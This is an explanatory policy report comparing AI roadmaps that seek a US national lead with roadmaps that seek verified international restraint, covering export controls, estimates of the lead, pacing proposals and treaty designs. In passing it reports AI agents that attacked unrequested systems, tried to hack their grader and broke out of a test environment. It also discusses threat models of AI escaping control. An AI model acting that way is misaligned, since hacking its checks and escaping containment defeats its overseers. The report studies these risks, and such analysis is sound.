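# Conflicting first steps in AI roadmaps that aim at a national lead and AI roadmaps that aim at international restraint

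## What it means for two AI roadmaps to conflict in their first steps

An AI roadmap is a plan that names a desired end state for advanced AI and the steps expected to lead there. Most concern frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, and most focus on the United States and China, because the best models and the bulk of the hardware are there. A lead-first plan aims to put one country or alliance, in practice the United States and its allies, well ahead in AI. A restraint-first plan aims for a verified international agreement to slow or halt frontier AI.

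Supporters of both kinds of roadmap often share a fear that AI systems more capable than people will escape human control, or that a few people will use them to take power. But they ask the US government to do opposite things over the next one to three years. Supporters of a national lead want it to keep advanced chips out of China, guard research closely and gather the country's AI effort into a heavily secured national project. Supporters of international restraint want China inside a system of mutual checks, which would require letting inspectors see research that the first group wants to guard.

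### Planning backward from an end state

Both kinds of roadmap are products of what policy analysts call backcasting. The planner picks a desirable future, asks what would have to be true just before it, then what would have to be true before that, and so on, until they reach something an official could start this year. The first step depends on all the reasoning that led to it, so two planners who disagree about one intermediate step can recommend opposite first steps.

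Marsh's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* sketches one plan that aims at a national lead and one that aims at international restraint. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can.) The essay is a guest post for AI Futures, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Its national-lead plan, called Plan B, aims for people to still be in control of very powerful AI. For that they need time to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. The United States would gain this time by building the most capable systems it can still control, then using its lead to have those systems do alignment research. Marsh estimates that the lead must be a year or more, so rivals have to fall behind and stay there. That points to first steps such as withholding chips, protecting models from theft and pooling American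 hardware.

Plan A, the restraint-first version, needs the same time and gets it through an agreement, chiefly between the United States and China, to slow down together. Neither country would keep to the agreement without good evidence that the other was not training models it prohibits. Getting that evidence requires counting the world's AI chips and having some way to tell how they are being used. The first steps are therefore a registry of chips and their owners, equipment that lets a data center run approved models but not train new ones, and an early, modest deal under which each country reports its AI progress and lets the other check its large data centers.

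Both plans include a slowdown. In Plan B, the leader slows down alone and late, using the lead it has built over its rivals. In Plan A, everyone slows down together and earlier. The more capable China is, the less time the leader has for a slowdown under Plan B, whereas Plan A's slowdown depends on China taking part. Most of the disagreement over first steps follows from this difference.

The two plans also depend on different beliefs. Plan B makes sense only if a one-year lead is achievable and whoever holds it will use it to work on safety. Plan A makes sense only if China would sign an agreement and cheating would be detected in time. Marsh thinks Plan A is much better than Plan B but the least likely to happen, and that the most likely outcomes are races among companies with little government involvement. Other people want an American lead for military or commercial reasons and don't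 intend to use it for safety. Their first steps look like Plan B's, but their later steps are quite different.

### The terms of the dispute

The lead is the number of months the follower needs to match what the leader can do today, assuming the leader keeps advancing. Compute means the chips, data centers and power that developers use to train and run AI models. Chip export controls are government limits on selling another country advanced AI chips or remote access to them. Equipment controls limit sales of the machines that make such chips.

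Verification is how each party to an agreement checks that the others comply. Most proposals begin by counting compute, since it is bulky and easy to count, but the count is already incomplete. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cited trade data suggesting that smugglers had moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. A registry that relied on declared sales would miss those chips.

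In negotiation, a party's fallback is what it can expect if there is no agreement, also called its BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement). The bargaining range is the set of agreements that both parties prefer to their fallbacks. A government that expects to win a race safely will find fewer agreements worth signing than one that expects the race to end in disaster.

### Four kinds of conflict

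Some steps exclude each other. The United States can refuse to sell China any advanced AI chips, or it can sell China chips that report their location to encourage it to accept verification, but it cannot do both with the same chips in the same year. Marsh prefers the conditional sale, though with low confidence, and notes that people at AI Futures disagree about export controls in general.

Other steps are compatible in principle but need the same people, money or political support. As of 2025, Marsh counted only a handful of people across the three branches of the US government who understood where AI development was heading. The essay recommends new experts above all for the White House and the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security runs the export controls. An official there who spends the year tightening license rules can't use that time to work on a chip registry.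 Hiring would only partly ease the shortage, because the plan to refit data centers alone would require a few thousand vetted installers and auditors.

A step can also change what the rival will agree to. Suppose Congress passes a law that lets the federal government pool the compute of American companies to stretch their lead. Without a deal, the United States would then be better off than before and China worse off. If Washington already wants a deal and Beijing is stalling, the law may persuade Beijing to negotiate. If both want a deal about equally, the same law may make racing look so safe to Washington that it prefers racing to any agreement. Marsh does not claim to know which case is real, and probably no one can be sure before talks begin.

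Some first steps are also hard to undo. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that chip controls had slowed Chinese AI in the near term but had also set off a national effort to build a domestic chip supply. Nvidia, the American chipmaker, held 90 percent or more of China's AI chip market before 2023; in 2025, Chinese chips made up nearly 41 percent of it. The US government can lift a ban quickly, but the Chinese factories would remain, and American sales records don't cover the chips they make.

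These differences matter to anyone who hopes to find an order of steps that serves both plans. Steps that exclude each other can be taken at different times, with a ban first and conditional sales later. If both plans need the same staff, a bigger budget can help them hire more. But neither sequencing nor money helps much once an early step has moved a supply chain or convinced the other side that talks are a trick.

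### The main clashes

| Matter | Lead-first step | Restraint-first step | Main kind of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Withhold them from China | Trade them for Chinese acceptance of verification | Steps exclude each other; hard to undo |
| Who builds | A national project under one government | A joint project of several countries | Same staff and money; changes what the rival will agree to |
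| Research | Secret, in hardened data centers | Open to inspection | Steps exclude each other, at least in part |
| Pace | Speed now, so as to have time to spend later | Delay now, by all parties together | Changes what the rival will agree to; hard to undo |

Few people hold every position in one column. Marsh, who favors restraint, mildly supports controls on chipmaking equipment, arguing that they delay China's own chip industry, whereas controls on finished chips encourage it. Marsh's essay gives arguments for and against secrecy. Data centers that could resist a foreign intelligence service would greatly reduce the theft of models, but they would also hide progress from everyone outside, since "bad security is kind of like transparency." A developer who expects thieves to copy each new model also has less reason to rush.

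The last row of the table needs explaining because restraint-first planners are also in a hurry. They want AI development to slow down, but they want diplomacy to move faster because every year without an agreement adds chips to the world's stock, more of them Chinese-made, and makes it harder to count them all once there is an agreement.

### Where the two countries stand in late 2026

The United States is ahead of China in AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that every model at the top of its capabilities index since 2023 had come from an American developer. Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Those data stop around the end of 2025. Estimates published during 2026 range from about six weeks to 11 months, a spread wide enough to support very different policies.

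Estimates of the lag between leading AI models and their followers vary partly because they use different models and dates. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the best public model on December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 from the American company Anthropic, with the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot. An Anthropic model had reached Kimi's score 93 days before December 3. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4. It was 52 days on October 23, when Moonshot began selling access to the model, as Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. A lag of this kind grows daily until the follower's next release and then drops.

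Raschka's figures also show why it is risky to treat "open-weight" as a synonym for "Chinese." The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, nearly twice as far as Kimi. Many published estimates compare open models with closed ones, and they apply to China only because the leading open models are Chinese.

Score gaps cause a different confusion. Willison noted that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had given Kimi K3.1 Pro a 55 in October, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for three other leading American models. Earlier that month, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at about 3 percent, the lowest on record. But in July, Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) had reported that the earlier Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on cyberattack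 tests where top US models averaged 76.2. The 3 percent gap and the cyberattack gap come from different tests of different models, and neither measures a lead in time.

On cyber skills, where the military stakes are most direct, estimates of the gap in months are longer than Raschka's. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry based the estimate on the Chinese model GLM-5.3 on October 16, a week before Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to 10. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, as Claude Mythos Preview could when Anthropic announced it five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which sells a rival product, but their estimate is close to the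 other two.

The measured gap depends as much on the choice of test as on the field. *How far behind are open models?*, which drew on 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to tests they can see, so the private figure is probably a better measure of general ability. In May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) similarly estimated that China's DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind, based on an evaluation that included tests developers could not have trained on.

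The most useful comparison applies different measures to the same model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a July analysis by an independent commentator, estimated how far Kimi K3 was behind the frontier. The model was about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives heavy weight to short coding jobs and tasks for AI agents, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index, which adjusts for the difficulty of each test. Both figures give the time since the frontier was at Kimi K3's current level. scaling01 also estimated how long Chinese labs would need to match Mythos Preview, counting from its April launch. The estimate was just under nine months based on the trend for the two fastest labs and 11 months based on the trend for Chinese models as a whole, with wide margins of error on both.

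The lead is defined by the answer to that forward-looking question, which hardly any of the published figures provide. That answer can differ a good deal from the backward-looking gap. Epoch AI found that open models were four months and 8 index points behind on average in the first part of 2026. At the frontier's usual pace, which Epoch AI gives as 14 points a year, 8 points would take nearly seven months to cover. The frontier had evidently been climbing faster than usual, which made the backward-looking gap look short.

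All of these numbers leave out models that the laboratories have not released. scaling01 points out that Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before its public announcement, so the true lead could be at least six weeks longer than public comparisons show. The lead may also be growing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that the gap could reach nine months under tighter export controls and an American crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. The gap in hardware is already far larger. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's AI data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

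On the central estimates for 2026, the United States does not yet have the one-year lead that Plan B requires, at least in public models, so a lead-first planner would have to extend it. Restraint-first planners are uncertain about China's goals. Chan argues that Chinese policymakers are not trying to reach AGI and care more about efficiency and about spreading AI through industry. If so, Beijing might give up less by accepting a limit on frontier training than Americans assume, but it would also have less reason to make concessions to get one.

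## The case for securing a national lead first

In May 2026, when American models were several months ahead of Chinese ones, Anthropic published a plan to make the gap much wider. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two scenarios for 2028, by which time the company expects AI to be transforming economies and armed forces. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China has adopted AI faster than the United States has. Anthropic thinks policymakers' decisions in 2026 will determine which scenario occurs.

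### Anthropic's plan for 2028

Anthropic's main worry is the Chinese Communist Party. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and arrests, and AI could take over much of that work. It could also strengthen China's military, which Anthropic expects to deploy new AI capabilities "in weeks, not years." The company also argues that a close race would make AI less safe, because companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments would hesitate to regulate. In 2025, according to Anthropic, only three of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results.

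The plan depends on chips. In Anthropic's account, Chinese labs have the talent, energy and data to compete, but not the computing power or the money. The company cites an analysis in which Huawei's chip output, measured by total processing performance, is 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic argues that Chinese labs stay close anyway because they smuggle in American chips or rent them in foreign data centers, and use fake accounts to distill American models. It writes that cutting off both the chip access and the distillation might "lock in" the 12 to 24 month lead.

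Anthropic therefore wants the government to tighten controls on chips, foreign data centers and chipmaking equipment, and to spend more on enforcement. Second, it wants a law stating that this kind of distillation is illegal, and arrangements for American labs to share information about it with one another and with the government. Third, it wants Washington to promote American AI abroad, so that other countries build on American hardware and models before Chinese suppliers enter those markets. The first two requests reinforce each other, since a lab needs enough compute to make good use of distilled answers.

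The figure of 12 to 24 months is best read as a goal. Anthropic doesn't calculate how its policies would produce that lead, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with export controls in force for most of that time. The company would also profit from all three policies, because each would hold back its competitors or enlarge its market. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to want the calculation.

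Anthropic also says it supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, and that such talks are most likely to be productive when the United States has a large advantage. In its favorable scenario, the lead attracts allies, who adopt American AI and norms, and Washington gains leverage over Beijing. Anthropic mostly asserts this. It gives no example of a government that accepted a rival's rules because it was far behind, and does not explain why Beijing would trust rules written by the country holding it back. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, though Salib would also use American pressure to get an agreement.

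### Slowing down within the lead

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, once called substantially slowing AI untenable because authoritarian countries would keep going. But in September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the industry to slow down. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, known as recursive self-improvement. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

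The essay proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify it. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

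*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarizes Amodei's essay as arguing that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as American companies lead Chinese projects. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei also urged Washington to keep advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. It adds that China's commerce ministry took the essay as proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony."

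Simple arithmetic supports Amodei's limit. A leader that wants to stay ahead can delay its progress by at most the catch-up time, which is how long the follower needs to draw level if the leader stops. Suppose both countries normally improve by *f* points a year on some index and the follower is *G* points behind. If the leader stops, the follower draws level after *G/f* years. If the leader only slows to *s* points a year, the follower draws level after *G/(f − s)* years, but the leader also improves in the meantime, so its delay compared with running at full speed is still *G/f* years. With Epoch AI's figures for open models in early 2026 (*G* = 8, *f* = 14), that delay is about seven months, so a leader could stop for that long or run at half speed for about 14 months.

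Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. A seven-month lead would not give them enough time, but the lead described in Anthropic's May paper would. The two documents may therefore fit together best if export controls are seen as a way to build the lead that the slowdown would use. Without that lead, China would have to slow down too.

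The calculation assumes that the follower's pace doesn't depend on the leader's, but Anthropic's account gives reason to doubt that. If Chinese labs rely heavily on distilling American models, a slowdown in American progress would slow them too, because they would have less to copy. The United States could then delay longer than the formula suggests without losing its lead. A crackdown on distillation would widen the gap but weaken this effect.

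In November, Amodei (2026) restated the third step in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as seeking coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls." Amodei still rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, and outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a way of pacing the frontier as a whole. Parekh (2026) reports in the industry newsletter *AI* that, for the speed limit, Amodei wants a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and has delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks.

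### A lead with no slowdown

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 shares Amodei's position on chips but has no step at which anyone slows down. Its title begins "Winning the Race," and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the plan's claim that winning is "imperative" for the United States and its allies. The plan calls for denying advanced compute to foreign adversaries and tightening controls on chipmaking equipment, including key subsystems. Washington would press allies to adopt the same controls instead of selling China what American firms could not, and would promote exports of American AI to friendly countries.

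Much of this thinking goes back to *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He expected superintelligence to provide a decisive economic and military advantage and wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake." That same year, a congressional advisory commission on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI first.

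The administration has since moved a little toward Amodei's position. It took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, and its Accord on Super Intelligence advocated measures similar to embedded evaluators. But in September President Trump had indicated that he was not interested in pacing, as Leicht noted in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026).

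### Three uses of a lead

Supporters of a national lead often shift between three goals for it. The first is dominance, which in its extreme form means a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough for the leader to impose its will on all rivals. The second is a safety margin, or time the leader can use for caution without falling behind. The third is influence over the rules other countries adopt. All three appear in Anthropic's favorable scenario for 2028, but they call for different steps.

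| Use of the lead | How large it must be | Near-term steps it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Large enough that rivals with slightly older AI cannot defend themselves | Full speed at home, probably in a national project; secrecy; controls on chips and equipment; rapid military adoption |
| Safety margin | Longer than the delay the leader plans, with some allowance for error | Controls on chips and equipment; protection against theft and distillation; evaluators inside labs; a way to hold all American labs to the same limits |
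| Influence over rules | Large enough that other countries prefer American AI | Exports to third countries; joint controls with allies; safety rules at home that others could copy; a channel to Beijing |

Chip controls serve all three, directly or indirectly, which helps explain why people who disagree about slowing down can support the same bill. These people also tend to agree that the controls are urgent. In an earlier policy paper, Anthropic told the administration that the window for export controls was "now—not later." Equipment controls also require cooperation from other countries, because allied companies make some of the essential machines. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out that such restrictions work only if all the suppliers act together, and that no country wants to be the first to give up the Chinese market (CNAS 2026).

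The steps diverge after that. A government seeking a safety margin needs a rule that can stop its best lab from training a model, because otherwise it can't use its lead to slow down, whereas a government seeking dominance has no use for such a rule. The two aims also compete for time. If the United States builds a one-year lead and spends all of it on alignment, it will have safer models but no lead. In Anthropic's favorable scenario, the lead is still growing in 2028, so the United States has evidently not used it to slow down. The paper describes the "breathing room" as time for democracies to set rules and norms.

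Selling advanced hardware to other countries can extend US influence, but it conflicts with security because it gives Chinese companies more places to try to rent that hardware. Anthropic cited a report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asia. This was possible because US law at the time covered chip sales but not remote access. Export promotion and export controls can work together only if someone checks who the foreign data centers' customers are.

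### Whether racing serves the racer

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question the plan even on grounds of national self-interest. In their reconstruction, the case for racing assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it while others don't will have a decisive strategic advantage, that a country's security depends heavily on who gets that advantage, and that some rival is already racing or is likely to. They then ask how the payoffs to a country change if it takes the risks of AI seriously, and if a decisive advantage is harder to achieve than supporters of racing think.

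| What the country and its rival do | As supporters of racing see it | After counting catastrophic risks | After also doubting decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The country races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first column of numbers is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets a higher payoff from racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff to mutual racing because haste raises the risks that AI escapes control, that a small group misuses it to seize power, and that a rival starts a war to avoid defeat. Even successful alignment research addresses only the first of these risks. Haste also leaves less time for that research, since doubling the speed of development halves the time researchers have to study each generation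 of models before the next one replaces it.

In the last column, racing alone has the same payoff as mutual restraint, and the authors conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But racing still never has a lower payoff than holding back in that column, and it has a higher one if the rival races, so a country with any doubt about its rival would race. The authors warn against reading much into the numbers beyond their order, though here the order includes an exact tie. If the payoff for racing alone were even slightly below 3, for example because other countries would impose sanctions, each side would do best to hold back as long as it trusted the other to do the same. The authors favor this kind of enforcement but acknowledge that few concrete proposals for it exist.

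Much therefore depends on the fourth assumption. The authors decline to say whether a country should race against an opponent that is certain to race, because they think no opponent is certain to do so. They argued in 2025 that the AGI race had not yet begun and that racing could provoke one. Chan's view that Chinese policymakers are not pursuing AGI supports their argument. Anthropic replies that Beijing is highly motivated to lead in AI and has invested tens of billions of dollars, although a government can want leadership in AI without trying to build AGI first. Even *On Restraining AI Development for the Sake of Safety*, an essay on how restraint might work, acknowledges the danger of unwisely ceding ground to authoritarian regimes.

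The criticism fits some lead-first plans better than others. By the authors' definition, a country that races avoids constraints on its own developers and tries to slow its rivals. The Action Plan does both. Amodei, in late 2026, wants to slow rivals but not to avoid constraints at home, so the argument about haste at home applies much less to the "pacing" essays, though the argument about provoking the rival still applies in full.

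### From a better model to military superiority

Amodei claims in his September essay that a Chinese lead would enable Beijing to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard agrees that the United States should not stop while China continues, but thinks the essay leaves out most of the steps between having a better model and defeating an army. Drones need minerals, factories, energy, trained engineers and military units that know how to use them. One country could have the better model while the other has more robots in its factories, and a new release could reverse the ranking of models within a month.

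Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that a small lead may not be decisive. If AI improves in steps, a country at level 30 might overwhelm one at level 15 but have no decisive advantage over one at level 29. A leader would have to get many steps ahead, and a rival that feared this could steal the leader's model or sabotage or bomb its data centers. In 2025 they rated AI companies' security at two or three on a five-level scale, on which only level five would stop a determined effort by a well-resourced state.

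Cyberattacks are the lead-first side's best reply, because software can be deployed without building a factory. With access to Claude Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Attackers could presumably use such a model just as quickly. But China's GLM-5.3 was only about five months behind in building attack tools, so a cyber advantage gained quickly may also be short-lived. Outside cyberattacks, Anthropic's claim that militaries will field new capabilities within weeks is a forecast, and Anthropic acknowledges in its own paper that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI more quickly.

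In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) puts the American edge in AI compute at about nine to one and considers it more important to national power than a few months' lead in research. A country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more AI workers, including military ones if necessary. On this view, the United States could slow the development of its frontier models without giving up its main advantage. Parrack also warns that China might pool its compute while American companies kept theirs separate, or the export controls might fail.

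Bauschard is less persuasive in claiming that Amodei worries about AI escaping control but assumes that Chinese AI will obey Beijing. The passage Bauschard quotes allows that Chinese projects might lose control of their systems, or might keep control and use them against democracies. A stronger objection is that the lead itself could provoke a war. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it believed that American companies were close to AGI. Anthropic expects an overwhelming lead to deter aggression. Both could be right at different times, with the danger greatest while the lead is growing but China can still counter it.

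### When a leader would slow down

The safety-margin argument depends on the leader eventually deciding that it is far enough ahead. There is some evidence that companies will slow down before they have a one-year lead. Anthropic's delay lasted at least six weeks, and OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September, as Parekh reported. But six weeks is only about a fifth of the average seven-month gap between American and Chinese models, and both companies could reverse their decisions.

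They also have a financial interest in the answer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed how the industry should pace itself. Amodei's reply, in effect, is to have on-site evaluators and a law that binds everyone. In September, the industry had not agreed whether "paced" development meant limiting capabilities, compute or the share of resources going into new models. According to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, the November proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thinks even the September plan concedes too much.

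A government would find it hard to slow down even without a stake in any company. Estimates of the American lead vary so widely that officials who want to keep going can always cite a low one. A larger lead doesn't necessarily make slowing down easier. It lowers the risk of being overtaken, but it also gives the leader more to lose and may bring a decisive advantage within reach. Those who wanted dominance all along would then have their best argument for continuing.

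Amodei's November proposal partly avoids the problem by basing the decision on the model rather than the lead. A qualified agency could block a training run if a model had crossed a capability threshold without adequate safeguards. This test is easier to write into law than a judgment about how far the United States leads China. But it can conflict with the September rule that democracies should slow down only by the amount of their lead. If an American model failed the test when a Chinese lab was six weeks behind and the repairs would take six months, the November proposal would require the agency to stop the run, while the September rule would require it to let the run continue after six weeks.

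## The case for agreeing on restraint first

Supporters of restraint-first plans want China to slow down too, so that a slowdown doesn't have to end when the American lead runs out. Their most detailed plan is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026. It shares a name and a basic outline with the Plan A in Marsh's essay, but it is written as a year-by-year story that runs to 2040.

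In the story, the US government makes only good decisions, while other governments follow their own interests and cheat when it benefits them, as Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The plan is therefore a recommendation. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 80,000 Hours' interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, gives its authors' estimate that anything like it has a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Kokotajlo sees about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt the plan, but still considers it the least bad one available.

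### From a deal in 2029 to a restart in 2040

By 2029 in the scenario, American companies are about a year from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. A new president offers China a deal to ban intelligence explosions (runaway recursive self-improvement). Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat.

In Alexander's account, the two countries first take joint control of new chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and a few factories make them. Next they locate the existing chips, using customer records and searching for giant data centers, which are hard to hide. The AI Futures team estimates that this search would find 98.5 percent of them. Finally, each country moves its chips into data centers that the other's auditors can inspect.

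All new training stops for about six months in 2029 while technicians refit existing data centers so that they can serve customers but can't train large models. Builders also start on new training centers with built-in monitoring equipment. Training resumes in January 2030, although the AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* allows for a longer stop if the countries don't yet trust their protections against theft. From then on, only audited clusters may train frontier models, and their operators must publish their methods but not the finished models.

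In the early 2030s, companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba train better models under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. According to the summary in *Plan A by AI 2040*, the countries nearly stop raising it around 2035, when AI matches the best human experts at almost every task. Kokotajlo thinks that people could control systems at that level with fairly ordinary methods, and that the systems could still double economic output every year. Vast numbers of these systems would work on alignment in guarded data centers, with outgoing connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Development restarts in 2040 if the research succeeds; otherwise, the pause continues.

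Some readers doubt that the pause would work. In a comment on Mowshowitz's *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A*, a survey of the responses, one reader argued that people would lose control of millions of expert-level AIs no matter how closely they watched them. A reply in defense of the plan was that all legal AI research would be regulated and open to view, and that illegal research would be short of chips. That explains why no company would build superintelligence on purpose, but it doesn't fully answer the fear that the AIs would build it themselves. To prevent that, the plan depends on locked-down data centers and on AIs from different companies watching one another.

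The same reply put the chance that the deal collapses or badly degrades before 2040 at about 50 percent. This is hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's 15 percent chance of catastrophe. He thinks AI is more likely than not to escape control under race conditions, and a collapse would probably restart the race, so the risk from collapse alone would be about 25 percent. The two figures are consistent only if many of the failures are partial, or if the second race is much safer than the first would have been. Kokotajlo expects the extra years of safety research to help, but describes a race after a collapse as "at least not worse" than one without a deal and "maybe somewhat better."

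### Letting other countries catch up

Plan A intentionally shrinks the American lead in models. In an intelligence explosion, a company six months ahead could end up with vastly better AI than its nearest rival. If such explosions are banned, the same lead amounts to only six months of ordinary progress. Followers can also read how the leaders trained their models, and the ceiling gives them time to catch up.

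Kokotajlo wants countries to agree on restraint first mainly to prevent any one company or president from commanding the world's only superintelligent workforce. An agreement should also make war less likely. A nuclear power such as Russia, watching an American intelligence explosion from outside, might act first if it feared that AI would find a counter to its weapons within months.

The United States would keep its lead in compute throughout. If Parrack is right about the value of chips, it would give up the less valuable of its two leads. But the compute lead may stop China from signing. Mowshowitz reports two commentators' view that Beijing might accept equality but would never accept a deal that keeps it behind, and Salib argues much the same. Mowshowitz concedes that in that case there is probably no deal that both sides would accept, at least until both governments are more desperate.

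Kokotajlo doesn't claim that China wants such a deal now. He thinks its leaders probably don't take loss of control seriously and believe that time is on their side. They might change their minds after more incidents like the one in which an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face, or if they conclude that they can't overcome the American advantage in chips. A critic doubts the second possibility in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* because China already leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. Kokotajlo replied that if China were catching up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. But that would only change which government is reluctant. Fear of losing control of AI is the only motive in the plan that could affect both governments at once, whoever is ahead.

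### Data centers that a rival can destroy

A long slowdown creates a danger because the world keeps building chips during it. In Kokotajlo's example, companies that were a year from superintelligence in 2029 might be a month away in 2033 if the deal broke down. The AI Futures team estimates that cutting compute tenfold would make an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80 percent confidence interval of 3.5 to 8. If the relationship also holds for increases, ten times more compute would shorten a year to two months, and a hundred times more would shorten it to about ten days.

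Under the plan, each country could therefore destroy the data centers that the other builds after the deal. If the deal collapsed, both would then be back to roughly the compute they had in 2029. One method is to design chips that stop working unless they keep receiving a code from the rival government. The other is to build the new data centers within the rival's reach, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If troops came to seize a site, its staff would presumably wreck the chips first. Kokotajlo suggests using both methods. He wants the consequences of destroying data centers to be serious enough to deter a country from doing it over a trade dispute, but he doesn't want anyone firing missiles at data centers outside Washington.

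Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that easy targets can invite attack. Nuclear deterrence depends on weapons that survive a first strike, whereas these data centers would be valuable and exposed, so a government might feel it had to use them before it lost them. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo, raised the opposite problem, that once both economies run on AI, neither government may dare to destroy the other's chips because it would lose its own in return. Kokotajlo admitted that a country could call the others' bluff if those others thought its project was probably safe. Both objections could be right, since governments might be too timid to act against a risky training run but quick to act in a war over Taiwan.

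Tom Davidson, another critic, would avoid the problem by limiting new data centers while letting algorithms improve. If the agreement collapsed, the racers would have to spend years building before they could go much faster. Kokotajlo said he would be very happy with that version. He prefers his own because nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and because spare compute would let developers use safer designs even if those designs were ten times less efficient.

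### Halting AI instead of slowing it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risk of extinction from AI, has drafted a stricter treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming more capable. The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

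The draft bans training runs that take more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the proposed maximum. Companies could keep running existing models, but anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to house it in a monitored facility. The coalition would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence or undermine verification.

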